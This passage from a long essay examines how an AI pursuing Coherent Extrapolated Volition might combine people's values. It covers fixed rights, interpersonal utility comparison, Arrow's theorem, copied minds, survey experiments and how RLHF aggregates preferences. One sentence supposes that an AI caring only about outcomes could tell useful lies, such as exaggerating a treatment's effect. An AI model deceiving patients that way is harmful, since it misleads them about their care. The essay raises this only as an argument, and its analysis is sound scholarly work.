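The fallback is supposed to have some poetic justice. Suppose Alice demands that the AI include the part of her that would trample on everyone else if it could. If she thinks the powerful may act without regard for others, she can hardly complain when the builders disregard that part of her. Like Harsanyi, Yudkowsky leaves out part of a person and keeps the rest, but he decides what to leave out by what it would do with power, which excludes indifference as well as malice.

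The check may not catch people who would force their idea of a good life on others out of real concern for their welfare. It also gives extra influence to whoever contributes most, although Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. The extra influence is small, about 1.6 bits, because the process can end in three ways, with the original result, the fallback or a shutdown. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. In 2004 he was willing to give programmers three tries at a definition, which he also put at 1.6 bits. But those few bits could decide whether artificial people became slaves, and they would not help if the contributors were selfish too.

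### Fixed limits on what the AI may do

A simpler safeguard would be a bill of rights that no majority could override. In 2004 a questioner pressed Yudkowsky on why CEV didn't have one. He answered that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from the people who believe in it, so writing one in against the majority's extrapolated wishes would again be taking over the world. He also thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

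He thought programmers could refuse to help with what humanity wanted, either by not building the AI or by switching it off before its final launch. He also thought it proper for a CEV to decline some requests even if people's volitions agreed on them. He guessed that whatever replaced CEV would include a bill of rights, but he objected to programmers writing one at the start.

The requirements in *Position* are also fixed limits, since they hold regardless of what extrapolated people want. Competence is the AI's objective, while accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the AI may pursue it. The AI looks for the most useful thing it can do honestly and lawfully, and refuses if there is nothing. It doesn't weigh a lie against the good the lie would do. An AI that cared only about good results would soon discover useful lies. For example, it might exaggerate how well a treatment works, because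 overconfident patients are more likely to stick to it.

*Position* supports its case with surveys. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. These figures are a reason not to build an AI that adopts people's present values. They are a weaker objection to CEV, because many people who hit their children presumably believe that it is good for the children, and extrapolation would correct that belief if it is false.

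The constraints also wouldn't solve the selfish-majority problem. *Position* defines lawfulness as rules applying predictably and uniformly, and it treats unjust laws as a separate problem. A law that made every artificial person somebody's property could be perfectly predictable, and an AI could enforce it honestly. The programmers would need a rule against cruelty or slavery to forbid this, and Yudkowsky didn't trust himself to write that kind of moral rule.

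Yudkowsky's caution is a good reason not to make such rules permanent. In 2004 he also worried that rules are harder to remove from a system than to add. But the programmers could write a ban on torture that expired after a fixed time unless extrapolated humanity renewed it. If the ban was a mistake, it would only have delayed the majority. Without a ban, people might be tortured before a later vote stopped it, and the vote couldn't undo what had happened to them. Yudkowsky chose a collective procedure over separate worlds because people could reverse that choice later, and the same reasoning favours starting with the ban.

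## Whether one person's satisfaction can be measured against another's

So far we have assumed that 60 for someone in group X is exactly as good as 60 for someone in group Z. If the AI can't make that comparison, Z's complaint about outcome A has no basis, because nobody could say that Z's 0 is lower than X's 100, or that Z would gain as much from C as X would lose.

### Scales without a zero or a unit

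When we used gambles to measure Ann's utilities, we set her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 100, and a third outcome came out at 70. If we had set her worst at −50 and her best at 950, the third would have come out at 650, and the numbers would have described the same choices. In general, if the numbers *u* describe someone's choices, so do *au* + *b*, for any *b* and any positive *a*.

A person's satisfaction can be measured on different scales, just as 20 degrees Celsius is the same temperature as 68 degrees Fahrenheit. On every scale, Ann's third outcome is 70% of the way from her worst to her best, so the AI can compare one of her gains with another. To compare her gains with Ben's, it would need to know how many of his units are worth one of hers, and their choices don't reveal this. We can match two thermometers by putting them in the same bowl of water, but nobody has found a similar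 way to match Ann's scale with Ben's.

### Robbins's scepticism

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) thought that nobody would ever measure one person's satisfaction against another's. Many English economists of his day argued that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so taking from the rich and giving to the poor increases total satisfaction. Robbins replied that a person may value each extra pound less as they get richer, but we can't infer from this how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

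He argued that if you and I disagree about which of two things a man prefers, we can ask him or watch what he chooses. But we can't use these methods to find out whether the man gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than someone else gets from £2,000. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and asking them won't help, because each might claim to get more and neither can look into the other's mind.

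Robbins then imagined a man who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could call this claim hateful, but we couldn't refute it. Robbins didn't want anyone to act on it. He was willing to adopt the convention that people are equally capable of satisfaction, which helps keep societies stable, but he objected to calling it science. He wrote that being told he was as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour filled him with indignation and didn't make him a more docile democrat.

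*Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of a 1938 comment, calls the practical implications of the dispute over comparing people's satisfaction "very slender". That is reasonable for a finance minister, who can adopt a convention for making such comparisons and set a budget. But an AI that averages utilities needs an exact exchange rate between every two people's utilities, and its choice for the whole future could depend on those rates.

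### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the AI could avoid comparing people by using only their rankings of outcomes. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this leads to trouble. He set five conditions for a rule that turns people's rankings into one ranking for the group:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It ranks all the outcomes consistently, though it may have ties.
3. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group's ranking does too.
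4. The group's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

If there are at least three outcomes, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair of outcomes meets the fourth but can break the second, because P may beat Q while Q beats R and R beats P.

Giving points for each place in people's rankings avoids such circles but breaks the fourth condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which fifteen voters rank four outcomes, with four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. Six voters put P first and R second, and eight put R first and P second. The last voter ranks the outcomes Q, P, R, S, so R beats P by 52 points to 51. If that voter switches to P, Q, S, R, then P beats R by 52 to 51, even though every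 voter still ranks P and R in the same order relative to each other.

Idealising people doesn't remove the difficulty. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers theories on which moral facts depend on what a community of ideal advisers would prefer. If the advisers still rank things differently, somebody has to combine their rankings. The same would be true of extrapolated people who still disagreed.

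### Sen's way out

Sen (1999) explains in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that Arrow's result depends on Arrow's refusal to compare people. Knowing everyone's utilities doesn't help the AI if it can't compare one person's with another's. Suppose Ann's utilities for two outcomes are 80 and 30. On another scale that fits her choices equally well, they are 1 and 0. Anyone else who prefers the first outcome can also be given 1 and 0, however strong their preference. So if the AI may look only at those two outcomes, as the fourth condition requires, and can't compare different people's scales, the numbers give it no more information than a ranking would.

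Even limited comparisons help. If the AI can tell who is better off than whom, without knowing by how much, it can use maximin, which meets all five conditions. If it can compare gains and losses, it can add up utilities. It can also count dissatisfied people if it knows which outcomes each person finds unacceptable, though it then needs a fixed way to break ties.

An averaging AI may not need exact comparisons either. As Sen points out, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't measure anyone's feelings exactly. In the table of ten people, suppose the AI knows only that nobody's unit is worth more than twice anybody else's. The case against A is strongest if the units of Y and Z are worth twice as much as X's. Even then, if the AI moves from A to B, X loses 150 points and Y and Z gain the equivalent of only 140. Moving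 to C or D is worse. The AI could therefore choose A without knowing the exact exchange rates. If the rates could differ by a factor of three, it couldn't be sure.

Even fairly rich comparisons leave the AI with few rules to choose from. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers studied the case where the AI can compare both levels and differences of utility between people but has no meaningful zero. They kept Arrow's conditions, slightly strengthening the third, and added a few more. For example, it mustn't matter who is who, and a person who will be best off whatever is chosen mustn't always get their way. They proved that the AI must then either add up utilities, except perhaps when there are ties, or use leximin, Rawls's refinement of maximin. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, likewise argues that even with such comparisons, the possible rules are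 insensitive to a range of questions about distribution. The AI can't use the power mean in this case because that requires a meaningful zero.

### What each rule has to compare

Averaging, maximin and the Nash product need different comparisons. Suppose the members of Z say, like the man in Robbins's example, that they feel everything ten times as strongly as the AI had assumed. If the AI believes them, it multiplies their utilities by 10, so that they get 0 from A, 200 from B, 400 from C and 450 from D. Or suppose it decides that it has put their zero in the wrong place, and adds 100 to all their utilities, including their baseline. The three rules respond as follows:

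| Utilities of Z | Averaging | Maximin | Nash product, with original baselines of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | D | C |
| Multiplied by 10 | C | B | C |
| Increased by 100 | A | B | C |

Averaging requires comparing differences in one person's satisfaction with differences in another's. After the multiplication, C averages 128 and D averages 126, while A stays at 68. Adding 100 doesn't change the choice, because it raises every outcome's average by 20.

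Maximin requires comparing people's levels of utility. Once the members of Z have 200 under B, the worst-off people there are those in X and Y, who have 70. That is higher than the minimum under any other outcome, so maximin picks B. Maximin doesn't depend on how large the gaps between people are. If we took the square root of everybody's original utilities, it would still pick D, whereas averaging would switch from A to B.

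The Nash product needs neither comparison, but it does need a baseline. Multiplying Z's utilities by 10 multiplies the product by the same factor for every outcome, so the order stays the same. Adding 100 to both Z's utilities and Z's baseline leaves Z's gains unchanged. The Nash product can avoid comparing people because it breaks Arrow's fourth condition: its ranking of A against C also depends on a third possibility, what happens without a deal.

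This makes the Nash product very attractive if Robbins was right. But if the members of Z really feel everything ten times as strongly, the product does not reflect this. Doubling one person's gain counts as much as doubling anyone else's, even if one gain is the end of a lifelong illness and the other is a slightly better view.

### Imagining other people's lives

Harsanyi thought that we compare people by imagining ourselves in their place. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, explains that Harsanyi's "extended preferences" are preferences between "histories", Adler's term for a particular person's life in a particular outcome. One history might be being Phil in one outcome, and another being Jim in a different outcome. Comparing them requires imagining having Phil's tastes as well as his job and health. If he loves opera and you don't, imagining how much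 you would enjoy his opera tickets won't show you how much he enjoys them.

The AI can then use gambles to put the satisfaction of X and Z on a common scale. Suppose Raj compares two lotteries. One gives him an equal chance of living as a member of X or of Z under outcome A, and the other gives him the same chances under outcome C. If he is indifferent between them, then on his scale X loses as much as Z gains when the AI moves from A to C. Harsanyi assumed that everybody would have the same extended preferences, so it wouldn't matter whether the AI asked Raj or someone else.

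Adler finds two flaws in the method. First, some attributes are so basic to who you are that nobody without them could be you. If Raj couldn't have been born to other parents in another century, he can't imagine himself living the life of someone who was. Second, he may prefer one life to another for reasons other than how well off he would be. He might rather be a poor honest man than a rich swindler because swindling is wrong.

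Adler proposes comparing lives through sympathy instead of empathy. Raj asks which life he would prefer for the person who lives it, if he cared about that person. A mother can want what is best for her baby without imagining that she is the baby. Adler also drops the assumption that everyone will agree. Comparisons therefore depend on the judgments of many sympathetic spectators, and some pairs of lives may be left unranked.

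This seems better than Harsanyi's version, and it suits CEV because extrapolated people would know far more about one another's lives than we do. But they might still disagree about whether X loses more than Z gains. The AI could accept only the comparisons they all agree on, which might be enough in cases like Nero's. Otherwise it would also need a rule for combining their opinions about how to compare people.

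### Looking for intensity in the brain

A superintelligence might measure how strongly people want things by looking at their brains. For the person with circular preferences among pizza toppings, Arbital suggests judging enjoyment by "emotional intensity as measured in neurotransmitters", but that only compares one person's pleasures with each other. Using the same measure to compare two people invites Robbins's objection that such a test measures neurotransmitters, not satisfaction.

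Attention may be a better measure. A strong desire, such as wanting a toothache to stop, tends to hold a person's attention. But if Ann has more attention to give than Ben, the AI must decide whether a desire that takes up half of her attention is as strong as one that takes up half of his, or stronger.

Attention and pleasure may also be the wrong things to measure. Someone craving a cigarette can think of little else, while someone who has calmly decided to leave her savings to strangers may rarely think about it. CEV is supposed to give people what they would want on reflection, and on reflection the bequest may matter far more to her than the cigarette does to the smoker. No known quantity in the brain measures how much a considered judgement matters to the person who made it.

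### Giving everyone the same range

A simpler approach is to rescale everyone's outcomes so that their worst is 0 and their best is 1, as we considered for the utility monster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if welfare means getting what you want, this might give comparisons a factual basis, because we can observe which outcomes people like most and least. But it creates problems with expensive tastes and, again, with adaptive preferences.

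Equal ranges can also give trivial wishes as much weight as serious ones. Suppose Ben cares only about the colour of the sky, which he would slightly prefer to be a little bluer. His preference runs from 0 to 1, and so does Ann's preference for a happy life over a miserable one.

A more technical flaw is that the scale depends on outcomes that nobody would choose. With the original four outcomes, as we saw, A wins with a rescaled total of 6.8, against about 6.2 for B. Now suppose the AI discovers a fifth outcome, E, which gives each member of X −1,000, each member of Y 45 and each member of Z nothing. Everyone thinks that E is at least as bad as any other outcome. Yet adding it changes the result:

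| Outcome | X's share of the total | Y's share | Z's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 1.80 | 0.00 | 6.80 |
| B | 4.86 | 3.00 | 0.89 | 8.75 |
| C | 4.82 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 8.40 |
| D | 4.75 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

B now wins, although nobody feels differently about A and B. Before, the members of X had a range of 55 points, from 45 to 100, and the 30 points between A and B made up more than half of it. Now their range is 1,100 points, and the same 30 points make up less than 3% of it. They have lost nearly all their influence over the choice between A and B because they would hate E.

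This matters for CEV because a superintelligence could presumably do far worse things to people than they have yet imagined. The people for whom these outcomes would be worst would then have the least influence on all other decisions. The AI could fix the range in advance by considering every possible future, but then, as with shortfalls, it couldn't decide anything until it knew each person's best and worst possible futures.

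Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose scaling each person's utilities to have the same variance instead of the same range. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean, so it depends on all the outcomes, not just the best and worst. They think this does more to give every party an equal say.

Using variance doesn't prevent the trouble with E if every outcome counts equally, because A wins with the original four outcomes and B wins once we add E. But variance has an advantage, because the AI can give some outcomes less weight. If E has only 0.01% of the weight, it increases the spread of X's utilities by about an eighth, and A still wins. The result then depends heavily on the weights, which somebody has to choose. The way the AI lists the outcomes can also matter, because counting fifty slightly different versions of D as fifty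 outcomes changes everybody's variance.

Both methods seem easier to defend as ways of sharing influence than as ways of measuring satisfaction. Stretching Ben's scale doesn't make his wish for a bluer sky intense, but we might still do it because we think he should have as much say as Ann.

### Units and votes

For an AI that adds up utilities, measuring people's satisfaction and deciding how much they count are the same problem. It multiplies each person's utility *u* by a weight *w*, and since

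*w* × (2*u*) = (2*w*) × *u*,

doubling someone's unit has exactly the same effect as doubling their vote. If an AI favours Ann, nobody can tell from its choices whether it thinks she feels things more strongly or thinks she deserves more votes.

The instruction "everyone counts equally" is therefore incomplete. An AI that scales everyone's satisfaction to the same range ignores differences in intensity, while one that measures intensity from the brain gives people with strong feelings more influence. A programmer could sincerely promise everyone an equal vote and still give Z ten times the influence of X through the choice of units.

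The Nash product separates a person's unit of measurement from their number of votes. Changing the unit doesn't affect how the product ranks the options, but giving someone a second vote can, because it means multiplying by their gain twice.

Yudkowsky would give equal weight to everyone now alive. A reader commenting on Arbital objects that this doesn't suit CEV's purpose. If CEV is meant to have people cooperate instead of fighting over the AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator, who could all cause trouble for the project. The reader also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to be fair. They could share out all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people could justifiably object to either.

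The reply cites new sections of the article, which defend giving every living person an equal vote as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. This includes young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, since it would be unkind to ignore living people merely because they are powerless. It leaves out the dead, including the physicist Leo Szilard, but the living can include him later if their extrapolated volitions favour it.

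Other ways of sharing out votes also have supporters. But giving people enough influence to stop them from defecting would reward those who can do the most damage, which is hard to call fair. The more serious problem with equal votes is the choice of unit. "One person, one vote" is an obvious place to stop arguing, but once somebody asks about units it becomes "one person, one unit of variance across a weighted list of possible futures", which is no longer an obvious rule to settle on.

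### Copied minds

Equal votes also require the AI to count people, which could become difficult if minds can run on computers. The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a villain who hears that CEV will begin in a week. The villain scans his brain and makes a trillion copies, giving each a slightly different experience so that they count as separate people. Everybody else on Earth together then has less than 1% of the vote.

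Far fewer copies would be enough to change the choice in the table. If each member of Z made two copies of themselves, Z would have six members. The total utility would then be 720 for C and 680 for A, so an averaging AI would switch to C, just as it did when Z's utilities were ten times as large. The Nash product's choice would also change, from C to D, once Z had 20 members. Maximin's choice would remain D however many copies they made, because the number of people in a group doesn't affect it.

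One response is to give a mind less weight the more it resembles other minds, so that a trillion near-copies count for little more than one person. But this would also shift votes from ordinary people who are alike to eccentrics. Another response is to count only those who were alive on some date before copying became possible. But groups that had more children before that date would still have more votes, and it isn't obvious that they gained those votes more fairly than the villain did.

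A date seems the best practical defence of these, because nobody can respond to it by making copies afterwards. But it wouldn't settle what the AI owes the copies. If they are conscious and have lives of their own, then a trillion people want what the villain wants, and an AI that ignores them excludes nearly everyone.

### What reading minds would settle

If a superintelligence could read minds, it would at least know what people wanted without relying on what they said. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule always picks a single winner, can pick any of at least three outcomes and has no dictator, somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. In the example with fifteen voters, the last one prefers P to R and could get P by pretending to hold the second ranking. An AI that read the voter's mind would detect the pretence, although people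 could still try to change what the AI would find, as the villain did by copying himself.

The AI could also test some claims that Robbins thought nobody could refute. If the man who boasted about his caste had a brain like everyone else's, and it responded to good fortune in the same way, we would have good reason to think he was wrong. Robbins could answer that this tests brains, not satisfaction. But the same doubt applies to whether other people feel anything at all, and we reasonably believe they do because they are so much like us. The inference is weaker for people whose brains differ a lot, and weaker still for minds that run on computers.

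More knowledge about brains wouldn't settle whether the AI should go by pleasure, attention or considered judgement when they conflict, or what it should do with accurate comparisons. Sen notes that maximising total utility would give a smaller share of income to a person whose handicap makes them get less enjoyment from any income. Suppose the AI has 30 hours of help to divide between Ann and Ben, and a perfect measurement shows that Ann gets exactly twice as much satisfaction from each hour as Ben does. Averaging gives all 30 hours to Ann. Maximin gives her 10 and Ben 20, so that they end up equally satisfied, while the Nash product, with a baseline of no help for either, gives them 15 each.

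## What people choose, and what language-model training does

An AI can't determine by measurement alone whether Ann should get 30, 15 or 10 hours of help, but researchers can ask people which division they would accept. Their answers matter even though CEV is supposed to follow extrapolated versions of people. Present people have to tolerate the project, and are more likely to if its way of combining values seems fair to them. Their opinions are also weak evidence of which rule they would choose after extrapolation.

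### Three proposals for a health department

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested averaging against the Nash product. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, which would affect three equally large groups. Depending on the scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the journey to it, or added years to people's lives. One scenario offered these savings per visit:

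| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Participants had to pick the "best compromise". Proposal two has the highest sum, and so the highest average, but it gives the first group almost nothing. Proposal three has the highest product.

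The main scenarios allowed only three outcomes, 1, 51 and 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of the 19,657 scenarios of this kind, and Moore and colleagues tested 18 of those. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and ran four versions of the survey with 102 people each. One version gave only the numbers. Another added a bar chart on which the proposal with the highest sum covers the largest area. A third added a three-dimensional chart on which the proposal with the highest product fills the largest volume, and the last had both charts. Where the rules disagreed, people chose as follows:

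| Version | Highest product | Highest sum | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| No chart | 54% | 17% | 29% |

People who saw only the area chart chose the highest product most often, even though that chart might have nudged them towards the sum. Many people without a chart seem to have struggled. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of people without a chart chose it, compared with 64% to 76% of people with charts. All the participants had passed a chart-reading test that four out of five applicants failed, so they were not typical Americans.

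These people clearly rejected the highest sum, but they may not have rejected averaging, because the numbers were dollars, days, minutes and years, not utilities. Moore and colleagues note that adding the logarithms of the outcomes ranks the proposals in the same order as multiplying the outcomes. Someone who thinks each extra dollar does people less good than the one before could therefore average utilities and still choose proposal three. They would choose it if they thought the second $50 did a group less than half as much good as the first. Moore and colleagues included outcomes other than money to guard against this, but people may also think the first extra year of life matters more than the fiftieth.

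The main scenarios also don't distinguish the Nash product from some of the alternatives. When the only outcomes are 1, 51 and 101, it always ranks proposals the same way as leximin, Rawls's refinement of maximin. Both rank proposals first by how few groups get 1, then by how many get 101. A power mean with an exponent of 0.5 also picks proposal three, although it ranks X, Y and Z differently from the Nash product.

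Moore and colleagues also ran scenarios with outcomes anywhere from 1 to 101. They report the same trend, and a strong preference for the Nash product over maximin where the two differ. They also compared the Nash product with a rule that adds up outcomes and subtracts a penalty for inequality. People preferred the Nash product at most sizes of penalty, but at two moderate sizes the two rules always led to the same choice. So people seem to want something between averaging and maximin, but the study doesn't show exactly where.

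The wording of the question may also have affected people's choices. Asking for the "best compromise" encourages people to look for a proposal that every group can accept. If the researchers had asked which proposal would do the most good, more people might have chosen the one with the highest sum.

### How often the rules disagree, and what models chose

Moore and colleagues also looked for disagreements between the two rules in existing collections of moral judgements. They found them in 0.7% of the cases they built from the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from the Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against an action. The second figure is about 1.5%, although the paper prints 15%. In one of these cases, Jake is having trouble with his girlfriend, and his friend Owen wants to send her flowers in Jake's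 name. The result is against sending the flowers if the values are added up, but in favour if they are multiplied.

These percentages are rough, because they depend on how the researchers turned judgements into numbers. They are also a poor guide to CEV. The rules would lead to different choices far more often if an AI were picking one future out of billions instead of one proposal out of three, because with so many options, the best future under one rule is less likely to be the best under another.

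The same researchers gave their scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models. Without a description, GPT-4 chose the highest product in 63 of the 72 cases where the rules gave different answers, and Claude 3 did so in 67. Neither ever chose the highest sum. Moore, Levine and Choi (2024) concluded in *Perceptions of Compromise*, a short early report, that capable models share people's preference for a contractualist approach.

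When both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 cases, while guessing would have produced about 13. People without charts did hardly better. Charts helped them a lot, but a description of the sum raised GPT-4's score only to 18. GPT-4 did well when the researchers asked it directly for the proposal with the largest area or volume, so it was apparently choosing compromises in some other way. A test of which rule a model follows should therefore include cases where the rules agree as well as cases where they disagree.

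### Choosing before you know your place

In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran an experiment on the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. Small groups of students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before any of them knew which income they would get. They could choose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls recommended, or the average income, as Harsanyi recommended. They could also maximise the average subject to a limit, such as a guaranteed minimum or a maximum gap between the richest and the poorest. The experimenters then assigned incomes by chance and paid the students accordingly. Most groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

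Moore and colleagues cite these experiments alongside work by Bruner, who found that people prefer the highest total to the highest minimum. Both results count against maximin, but guaranteeing a minimum also differs from plain averaging. In the table of ten people, a guaranteed minimum of 20 selects outcome B, a minimum of 40 selects C, and a minimum of 45 selects D. So people who agree to guarantee a minimum can still disagree about which outcome to choose if they haven't agreed on its level.

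Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had their own money at stake, whereas Moore's participants were judging other people's medical visits. But the sums were small, and nobody had to live with the result for long. People might want a much higher guarantee if they were choosing the whole future. The students were also dividing something that everyone wants more of, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would choose among futures that some long for and others find abhorrent.

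A popular rule can be unfair. If 95% of people accept a rule that sacrifices the other 5%, their acceptance doesn't make the rule fair to the 5%. Even unanimous acceptance may not make a rule fair because, as Scanlon points out, self-sacrificing people may accept a burden they could reasonably refuse. The builders of an AI can use experiments like these to learn which rules would provoke opposition, but someone can accept all the data and still think the popular rule is wrong.

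### Training as an election

Companies that train language models already combine the preferences of many people, often without deliberately choosing a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at two answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Usually one reward model learns from everybody's comparisons together. If *r*(*a*) is the score of answer *a*, the reward model assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

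1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))),

so an answer that is one point ahead should win about 73% of the time.

The formula would suit a single person who sometimes makes mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when the comparisons come from people who disagree, the scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. It is the points system from the earlier voting examples, in which a candidate in effect gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The reason is roughly this, if people compare every pair of answers equally often:

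1. The scores that fit best make each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If the reward model predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit.
2. The higher an answer's score, the more wins the formula predicts for it.
3. An answer with more wins therefore gets a higher score, whoever supplied the wins and however strongly they felt.

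Suppose the ten people in X, Y and Z compare the four outcomes two at a time, always choose the one they prefer, and toss a coin when they are indifferent. A wins 65% of its comparisons, B 70%, C 45% and D 20%. The reward model would rank B first, whereas averaging ranks A first, the Nash product ranks C first and maximin ranks D first. If A gave each member of Z −1,000 instead of 0, the percentages would be the same.

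Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences does harm. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from poor families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it would raise average utility by 9.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons would favor leaving it out. Extrapolation might help here, since a rich student who understood what the grant meant to others might be happy to skip over the mention. But the reward model is trained only on the preferences people have when they click.

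Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The reward model does rank answers by average utility if people's differences are random noise that is similar for every answer. But the Pell Grant helps poor students in particular, so differences over it aren't noise of that kind. People who compare answers can also gain by lying, as the last of the fifteen voters could.

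One advantage of ignoring intensity is that the fanatics who gained so much power in the parliament of delegates would gain nothing here by hating others more, because each vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree or were judging by different standards. They tried this on comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of a group of "jailbreaks", requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the new model, which used a score near the bottom of each answer's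 range, did so for 13%, and was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers. Judging an answer by its lowest scores is close to maximin, and works well when one of the standards is meant to catch harmful answers.

### How much average utility voting can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far training on comparisons can fall short of the highest average utility. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person chooses *a* over *b* with probability

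1 / (1 + *e*^(β(*u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*)))),

where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 10, someone will almost always choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth nothing, but will choose an answer worth 0.01 over an answer worth nothing only about 52.5% of the time.

The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

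(β / 2) × (1 + *e*^(−β)) / (1 − *e*^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, and 5 when β is 10.

To see where the 5 comes from, suppose 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. When the special answer is compared with another, the small group almost always chooses it, while the large group chooses the other answer only 52.5% of the time. The special answer therefore wins half its comparisons, as does every other answer. Nobody could identify it from these results, even though its average utility is about 0.048, five times that of the others.

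The small group can't show how much it cares, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. The problem gets worse as people choose more reliably, because how often they waver is a clue to how much they care. A superintelligence that could read minds wouldn't need such clues, so the limit applies to today's training methods and not to CEV.

When β is large, the distortion of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is at least about twice the limit. It can grow exponentially with β if developers keep the language model close to the way it behaved before this stage of training, as they usually do. Suppose most people love answer *c*, slightly like *a* and get nothing from *b*, while a tiny minority loves *b*. If most comparisons involve *c*, the minority's votes can give *b* a better record against *c* than *a* has, so *b* gets a higher score than *a*. This would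 do no harm if the model could give *c*. But if it hardly ever gave *c* before and has to stay close to that behaviour, it is left with *a* and *b*, and gives *b*, which is worthless to nearly everyone.

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, never exceeds the limit. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Such a lottery is a Nash equilibrium, which is unrelated to the Nash product. In the table of ten people, A and B tie with five supporters each, and both beat C and D. A, B and any lottery between them all qualify, so the method might still leave the members of Z with nothing. Gölz and colleagues count only a loss of average utility as a failure, but someone who wants a compromise would also count leaving Z's members with nothing.

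### Protecting smaller groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward model with several. It sorts people into groups by which reward model best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model by maximin, which means that each step raises the language model's score from the reward model of whichever group is currently worst off.

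They first tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of people with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than chance. They then trained language models and compared each with the original model. The model trained with a single reward won 45% of the comparisons when judged by the smaller group's taste, while the maximin model won 60%. The maximin model also did slightly better when judged by the larger group's taste, winning 57.5% of the comparisons, while the single-reward model won 55%.

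The maximin model gained with both groups, so we can't infer from its success how people would react if one group had to lose. The same limitation applies to another of the experiments, in which 80% of simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, because the maximin model learned to write reviews that were both positive and short. The comparisons between language models also used only 50 test questions, and GPT-4 was the judge, so no actual person said the results were more acceptable.

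Maximin brings back the problem of comparing people, because their choices between answers don't show how well off one group is relative to another. Somebody has to decide where the zero point is on each group's scale. Maximin also applies only between groups here, so a person whose tastes match nobody else's ends up in the nearest group, where the others can outvote them.

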